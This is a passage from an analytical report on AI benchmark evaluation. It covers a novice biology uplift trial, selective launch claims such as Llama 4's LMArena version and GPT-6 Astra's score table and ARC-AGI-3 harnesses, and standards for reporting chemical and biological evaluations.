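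The classification doesn't fully determine the safeguards either. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological protections as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 was also CB-1 but not CB-2, yet that model had lighter protections, which led thezvi to ask why Fable needed more. Anthropic treated the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and again chose the protections of Opus 5.

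### A laboratory trial with beginners

All these decisions assume some link between what a model can answer and what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that link in a laboratory with 153 people recruited in the Boston area, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading language models.

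The participants came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus particle of a type used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

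Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of DNA assembly problems. The models had no safety classifiers to block their answers. If high scores on such tests meant a large benefit to beginners, that benefit should have appeared in this study.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
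| All three core tasks, everyone | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended enough sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The first row is the primary endpoint, the outcome that Hong and colleagues had named in advance as the main one. It shows no significant difference, and two more successes in the language-model group would have put that group ahead. The p-value in the last row is below the usual threshold, but it comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would give about twice the p-value. Hong and colleagues also examined four tasks, so at least one p-value as small as 0.025 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

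Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The language-model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate harm, no effect and more than a doubling, although the statistical model gives an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as evidence equal to the result in the first row.

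The participants' behaviour helps explain the gap between the test scores and the results. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. About 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, even though several tests of these models rely on images. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some cell-handling techniques are probably better learned by watching someone than by reading.

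The trial also casts doubt on premise 1. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than expected. A test of tacit knowledge can't rule out much if the skill it measures isn't what stops beginners.

### Statistical power and the age of the models

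Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks, which meant they needed about 75 people per group. The actual completion rates were so low that the trial had far less power than planned.

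In the internet-only group, 6.6% of participants succeeded. If language models had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of their users would have finished, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If they had tripled the odds, about 17% would have finished, and the chance of detection would have been 73%. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one. For the primary endpoint alone, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

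Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without language models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 people in the language-model group would have finished, but only four did. Safety decisions now depend more on expert judgement because the question sets have saturated, yet these experts greatly overestimated how many people would succeed. They were too optimistic about beginners in general, but they may not have misjudged the ratio between the two groups' success rates. They put it at 2.25, which the trial can't rule out.

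The models in the trial were o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and others of the same generation. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so participants had little time with either. The trial is therefore a fairly close check on the decisions of mid-2025. It gives little evidence that those models transformed what a beginner could do. But it doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong to add safeguards. Both had said only that they couldn't rule out the danger, and the trial doesn't rule it out either. Even a factor of 1.4 might count as meaningful help, because specialists haven't agreed on what "meaningful" requires.

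The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after it ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer systems. Models with access to specialised biology software may avoid many of the sequence errors that held participants back. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and people who have since worked with them daily for a year or two may get more out of them. However, participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful, although that comparison was also imprecise.

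Unlike in a real project, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one piece of work through to the end. These omissions could hide a benefit if language models are good at planning and organising, or exaggerate it if the models can't help with the missing stages. Eight weeks may also have been too short, since the language-model group was ahead on most of the intermediate steps when the study ended.

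The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, was one of the study's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered the design before participants began and fixed the analysis plan before anyone knew the group assignments. These steps make it hard for a funder to influence the primary result, but they don't protect analyses added later.

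The trial also can't support or undermine the CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5, because CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that already include trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent expected experienced users to benefit most. To check that, researchers would have to run a trial in which trained scientists work on demanding but harmless design problems, with enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

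## Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra: how scores become launch claims

A developer announcing a new model chooses which version to test, which settings to use and which results to feature. Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how much the choice of version can matter. In a launch post that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta released a different version.

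LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes, without experts or an answer key. Visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, with more credit for beating a strong opponent. On the usual scale for such scores, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the votes.

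### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental version ranked second. The Decoder (2025) reports that it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for response style, such as length and formatting. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted responses with many emoticons. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

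The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. Visitors' votes are also an uncertain guide to usefulness. The Decoder points out that the older Qwen 2.5 stood above widely used Claude models in the same ranking. Still, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its LMArena score got a model that performed much worse on that leaderboard.

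LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that LMArena would update its own policies.

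Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Al-Dahle called this "simply not true" and blamed the model's uneven performance on companies that were still adjusting their software to run it. Grading problems lowered some of Llama 4's early scores. When Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index, though Maverick gained only one point.

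In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can keep test questions out of its training data and still pick the highest-scoring version for each test.

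LeCun was probably not a direct witness. He had recently said that he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements with the company's new AI leadership. But Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, quotes LeCun on the consequences inside the company, including his statement that Mark Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

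### What choosing the best version does to a score

As in the FrontierMath example, the best of several equally good versions usually scores too high by chance. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution:

expected best score = true score + c × SE

SE is the standard error of each score, and c depends on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With ten equally good versions and a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average (1.54 × 3).

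A developer gains less if it has to use the same version for every test. Suppose it ranks the ten versions by their average over five tests. That average has a standard error of 1.3 points (3/√5), so the winner's scores are on average about 2.1 points too high. If the developer instead picks the best version separately for each test, all five scores are about 4.6 points too high, and customers can't get one model that earned all five.

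*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025, while the academic laboratories had none.

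To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone could produce a gap this size. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

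If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, with the same standard error of 11 points, the best would have scored about 22 points too high. That is enough to pass several models in a crowded ranking, but it can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters, so it probably was better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but they reported conflicting figures of about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 points for twenty. Most of them work at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what Meta did.

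### The GPT-6 Astra table

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The announcement's opening text gives three benchmark scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The full results further down the page have 40 rows and compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model), three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten of the rows are shown here.

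| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed | In the opening text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1: 87.8% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% | Yes |
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | Claude Opus 5: 70% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | Claude Fable 5.1: 55.8% | No |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 73.8% | No |
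| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95.3% | No |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | Claude Fable 5: 53.5% | No |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 65.1 | Claude Opus 5: 68.1 | No |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | Claude Fable 5.1: 65.7 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | none | Claude Fable 5.1: 65.0% | No |

Of the 240 cells in the full table, 91 are empty. Thirteen rows contain no score for any other company's model. Astra leads in 21 of the other 27 rows, ties in one and trails in five. Only seven rows have a score for all six models, and Astra leads in four of these and trails in three. Astra therefore looks more dominant in the rows with few competitors than in the complete ones.

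OpenAI had a good reason to leave the two Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests, because they refuse most of the questions and a low score would have measured their safeguards. That doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini are also missing from those rows. Other gaps are harder to interpret. All three computer-use rows lack a score for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, so the Claude models Astra beats there are older ones. Five of the six alignment rows and both long-context rows compare Astra only with Sol or with no other model.

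The coding results in OpenAI's table don't clearly support its description of Astra as the best model for software engineering to date. Astra leads by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench and by 0.3 on DeepSWE, another test of programming agents, and trails slightly on both versions of FrontierCode. Meta had just published a higher DeepSWE score, 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, but OpenAI's table has no column for Meta. On FrontierCode, OpenAI also gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files. It took these instructions from its coding product and states that it did not optimise them for the test.

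On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points and is also behind Fable 5 and Opus 5. Sampling error is about one point for each score on an exam of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI appears to have copied the Claude scores from Anthropic, so different search tools could account for part of it. OpenAI published the result, but the opening text mentions neither it nor the Artificial Analysis index, on which Astra also trailed all three Claude models.

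### The maximum at any effort

Below the table, OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If Astra does best on one test at the "high" setting and on another at "max", each row shows the score from the better setting. As with Llama 4, the column may combine results from several configurations, although with Astra customers can select each of them.

OpenAI's practice of reporting the highest score across settings is defensible if the settings really differ. Someone with a hard problem will want the best setting, and a fixed setting might suit one company's model better than another's. But if six settings are equally good, the highest of their six scores is on average 1.27 standard errors too high. Every setting gets the same questions, so only variation between runs contributes to this bias. The bias is therefore small on tests with many questions or repeated runs, but large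 enough to matter for a lead of a few tenths of a point on DeepSWE or GPQA Diamond.

OpenAI adds that it tested its models in a research environment or through its developer API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol, though it says both are fast enough for this to have little effect. These adjustments are fairly ordinary, but on ARC-AGI-3 the choice of settings changed the score by 37 points.

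### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar games rather than expert knowledge. The games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

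ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the earlier parts of long sessions (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
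|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

Astra scores 34 points higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The games are the same, so Astra probably struggled in the Standard harness mainly because it kept losing its earlier reasoning. With the adapter, scores vary little between effort settings and follow no clear order, which suggests that the difference between 99.9% at "high" and 98.6% at "max" is mostly due to chance.

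OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that Astra used OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol used the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

OpenAI made its case for the adapter five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI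 uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and argues that a test without them doesn't show what its customers get.

This is a strong argument about products. A test with memory switched off doesn't represent well a model that people always use with memory on, and any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models, since it gives them all the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The foundation now publishes both results with separate labels.

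Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. OpenAI's mistake was to put results from both harnesses in the same row. If the adapter had raised Sol's 7.8% by the same proportion as it raised Sol's score on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%. Astra would still have been far ahead, so OpenAI had little need for the uneven comparison. Rivals can also gain a lot from a better harness. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, listed at 30.2% in OpenAI's table, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

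### From 100% to 39% on software exploits

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in software into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because a model's training data may include descriptions of old flaws, OpenAI also built a newer version using 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

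The score may have fallen because the model had memorised the old flaws, but the new tasks may also be harder. Browser makers keep adding defences, and each new task requires the model to run code of its own choosing in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this. If only 12 did, the highest possible score would be 60%, and Astra would have achieved about two-thirds of that.

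Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the original test to 5.5% on the new one, or to 11.5% in runs that were cut short less often by a step limit. This doesn't show whether the new tasks were harder or both models had memorised the old ones, since either would lower both models' scores. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by testing an older model on flaws of similar difficulty from just before and just after the end of its training data. A lower score on the later flaws would suggest memorisation.

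With only 20 flaws, the 39.0% has a standard error of about 11 points, so Astra's success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 60%, still well below 100%. The lower score may be more worrying for a safety assessment, however, because recent flaws are more likely to remain unpatched on people's computers. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws in this test, which it can't have remembered from published reports.

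Customers couldn't use most of this ability at launch. OpenAI ran the exploit tests without the safeguards of the released product, which refuses to write even a demonstration of an attack. The 100% score therefore belongs in a safety assessment, because it shows what the underlying model can do. As a selling point, it has the same weakness as Llama 4's LMArena score, since the version tested was not the version released, although OpenAI disclosed that it had switched the safeguards off.

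### Scores that changed after publication

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that several numbers had changed within hours. OpenAI had first published the page shortly after 2 p.m., then withdrew and restored it. The company said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

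| Result | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, the same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI later restored the scores of 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 5.5% for Sol. The FrontierMath scores match whole numbers of the 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1 went from 36 solved problems to 32, then to 34, and back to 36. The initial drop of four problems lowered its score by almost ten percentage points.

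OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version, harness and run, and that its corrections gave the best estimate of how the available models perform. The changes to the ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this explanation. A draft OpenAI had sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at "max" effort, while the published page gave 99.9%, the result at "high" effort. OpenAI probably switched to the higher of two genuine results, as "maximum at any effort" implies.

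Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, connected the changes with "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also criticised the system card for giving hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because versions and settings often shift in the last days before a launch.

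Haste explains the edits at least as well as manipulation does. Some edits helped Astra, but others raised its predecessor's score or improved Claude models' results on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. OpenAI also reversed several of the edits the next day, which a company trying to mislead readers would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't tell which runs OpenAI discarded or why, and it could have avoided most of the suspicion by listing the changes.

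### One Claude model, several scores

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic announced models in the same week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the companies' score tables and found that they listed different scores for Claude Opus 5 on tests with the same name. The last column of the table below comes from OpenAI's page.

| Test and model | Anthropic's table | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
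|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | not given | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | not given | 46.7% | 18.1% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Google copied Opus 5's score from Anthropic. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. It took its Claude results from the benchmark's official leaderboard because Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks OpenAI used, which is higher than the Opus 5 score OpenAI reported but lower than the one Anthropic reported. OpenAI's comparison is better because both models faced the same tasks under the official grading.

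On AutomationBench, which covers office work, the score Meta reports for Opus 5 is almost twice the one Anthropic reports. Sol's score differs by even more, so the cause is probably a different version of the test or a different harness. Opus 5 leads Sol in both tables, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. Anyone who compared Meta's 50.3% for Opus 5 with OpenAI's 41.4% for Astra would wrongly conclude that Opus 5 was well ahead.

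Marie sees nothing improper in copying a rival's published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. A developer that tests a rival's model itself may set it up badly. The problem arises when a company gives its new model the latest harness and the highest setting but compares it with older or less carefully tuned results. Four DeepSWE scores from four announcements can then look like a leaderboard, even though nobody ran the models under the same conditions.

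### Headlines and the "AGI era"

The 99.9% was probably the most widely repeated score in OpenAI's table. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) compared it with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The article also repeated the 97.6% on FrontierMath and the 100% on ExploitBench, but did not mention Humanity's Last Exam. It warned that nobody had independently reproduced any of the numbers, which was wrong for ARC-AGI-3, since ARC Prize had run the test itself. The Next Web later acknowledged that its comparison had mixed two harnesses.

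Other writers noticed the difference straight away. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published on launch day, put the lower score first in its headline. Willison reported both scores and noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the test. ARC Prize had published everything reporters needed that day, so the one-sided coverage reflects which page they relied on.

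Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed people to the "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's launch page also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treated his statement as third-party verification that the advance was real.

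GPT-6 Astra's result is evidence of a narrower advance than talk of an AGI era suggests. Its parity with human players is in the number of actions taken. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at "max" needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and explicitly declined to claim that Astra had it. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of ordinary work lacks. The result still surprised ARC Prize, which built the test and had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

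### The tests chosen for GPT-6.2

The introduction to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published for its next models in November 2026, instead emphasizes results from tests of extended work, namely Agents' Last Exam for professional tasks and Terminal-Bench-Science for research at a command line. GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath do not appear among the nine benchmark charts that thezvi lists. Two of these tests no longer separated the leading models well, which is a good reason to omit them. OpenAI had trailed on the third in September, so omitting it was also convenient.

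Price became a large part of the claim when OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* explains that OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at "max", Fable's most expensive setting. Astra's score also covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

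Fable's nine missing tasks can't reverse the result. OpenAI reported that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 59.3% in September. If that score still holds, the new Astra has about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. Fable would have had about 62% with full marks on all nine missing tasks, and about 55% with no marks on any of them. The new Astra's lead could still be partly chance, because the benchmark has only 122 tasks.

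The choice of setting matters more for the claim about cost. thezvi describes the charts as somewhat selected and calls this one the most extreme, because Fable at "max" costs so much for no obvious reason. But he says that in most of the charts the best scores are similar, and OpenAI's models reach any given score much more cheaply. Charts that show cost and score together are more informative than September's list of maximum scores because customers can see what an extra point costs.

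OpenAI also included the Artificial Analysis index, which its model did not lead. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Fable 5.2 had 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. On a financial analysis test, OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. This measure, pass^5, is stricter than the usual pass@1 and more useful to someone who needs the model to be right every time.

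On ARC-AGI-3, the new Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. The adapter score had room to rise by only 0.1 points, while the Standard score rose by 7.6. The Standard harness, which OpenAI had criticised as unrealistic, is therefore now more useful for comparing OpenAI's own models.

### South Korea's use of an index score

Governments also use these scores. 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reports that South Korea used the Artificial Analysis index to help assess models competing in its state-run project to develop domestic foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. Motif Technologies' Motif 3 had the highest index score in the second round, 47 points, but was eliminated in the overall assessment. The decision set off a dispute about benchmaxxing, which here means training a model to score well instead of making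 it generally better.

GPT-6 Astra's score added to the doubts about the index. Astra scored 61 on the version in use at its launch, the same as Sol, and tied for fifth among 202 models. Critics took this as evidence that the index had missed a major advance, and some in South Korea called for a review of how the project's third round would use the index.

An unchanged total doesn't show that the index failed, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Artificial Analysis found that Astra had improved greatly in some areas, with its hallucination rate on the company's knowledge test falling from 92% to 51%, but had become worse at others, including banking support and scientific programming. A government that wants a model for a particular purpose therefore needs the separate results.

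Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, warned that benchmarks inevitably differ from practical use and that evaluators should not rely on them too heavily. In the second round, the government eliminated the model with the highest score, so it did not base its decision on the index alone.

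## Reporting standards and law: what developers should or must disclose

A score in a launch table or system card means little unless the developer explains how it ran the test. Several groups of researchers have listed what that explanation should contain, and laws in Europe and parts of the United States now require some disclosure. The most detailed list for tests of dangerous knowledge is STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

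### What STREAM asks for

Researchers from GovAI (an organisation that studies AI governance), METR, SecureBio and Stanford University published *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns one point for meeting it fully, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

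| Group | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | A score has no meaning for safety until someone says which scores would be worrying |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the answer format, how experts made and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the responses | A short test is noisy, and a faulty key or a strict grader lowers scores |
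| Elicitation | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits | A low score may reflect a refusal or a poor set-up |
| Results | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A difference between two models may be chance |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none | "Expert level" depends on the experts |
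| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements | A reader can see whether the tests could have affected the decision |

One of the standard's sample answers shows how a threshold should work. An imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has them and would lead to further tests. The developer also has to state whether it set the threshold before or after the test, because a developer that set it afterwards could clear a model that scored 65% by choosing a threshold of 70%.

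Another sample answer shows why developers need to report results under several conditions. A hypothetical model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up and 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when the developer also raises the computing limits and takes the best of five runs. If the threshold for the ability is 60%, the developer could rule the ability out by publishing only the first result, but not if it published all three.

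All the information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that the makers of a test published elsewhere unless it repeats the baseline in its report. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

STREAM covers only question sets and similar benchmarks, and it assesses how well tests are reported, not how good they are. A developer could score full marks by fully describing a bad test. The description would still be useful, because outsiders could see from it that the test is bad.

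### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually graded each test separately, though only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements together. The three researchers invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the grades.

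For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report met the criterion fully. No single report came close to this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long written questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

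The three companies also disclosed different things about their results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of them gave readers both a comparison with experts and a measure of uncertainty.

A missing explanation can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, where the model must identify every correct option. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. On 322 questions, a nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. But a reader who saw equal scores would have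 concluded that o3 was no better at virology, which matters when a developer is trying to rule out a danger.

Reed and colleagues found that every report left out three important things: a sample question, a full account of how the company had elicited the model's abilities, and the results that would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but didn't explain how it would combine them into a decision. It also described one private set of 33 questions only as covering biological weapons and steps in making them usable, so readers can't tell whether the answers are simple facts or detailed plans.

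Reed and colleagues chose reports with unusually detailed documentation, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse in spring 2025. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. The graders had all helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Their general impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

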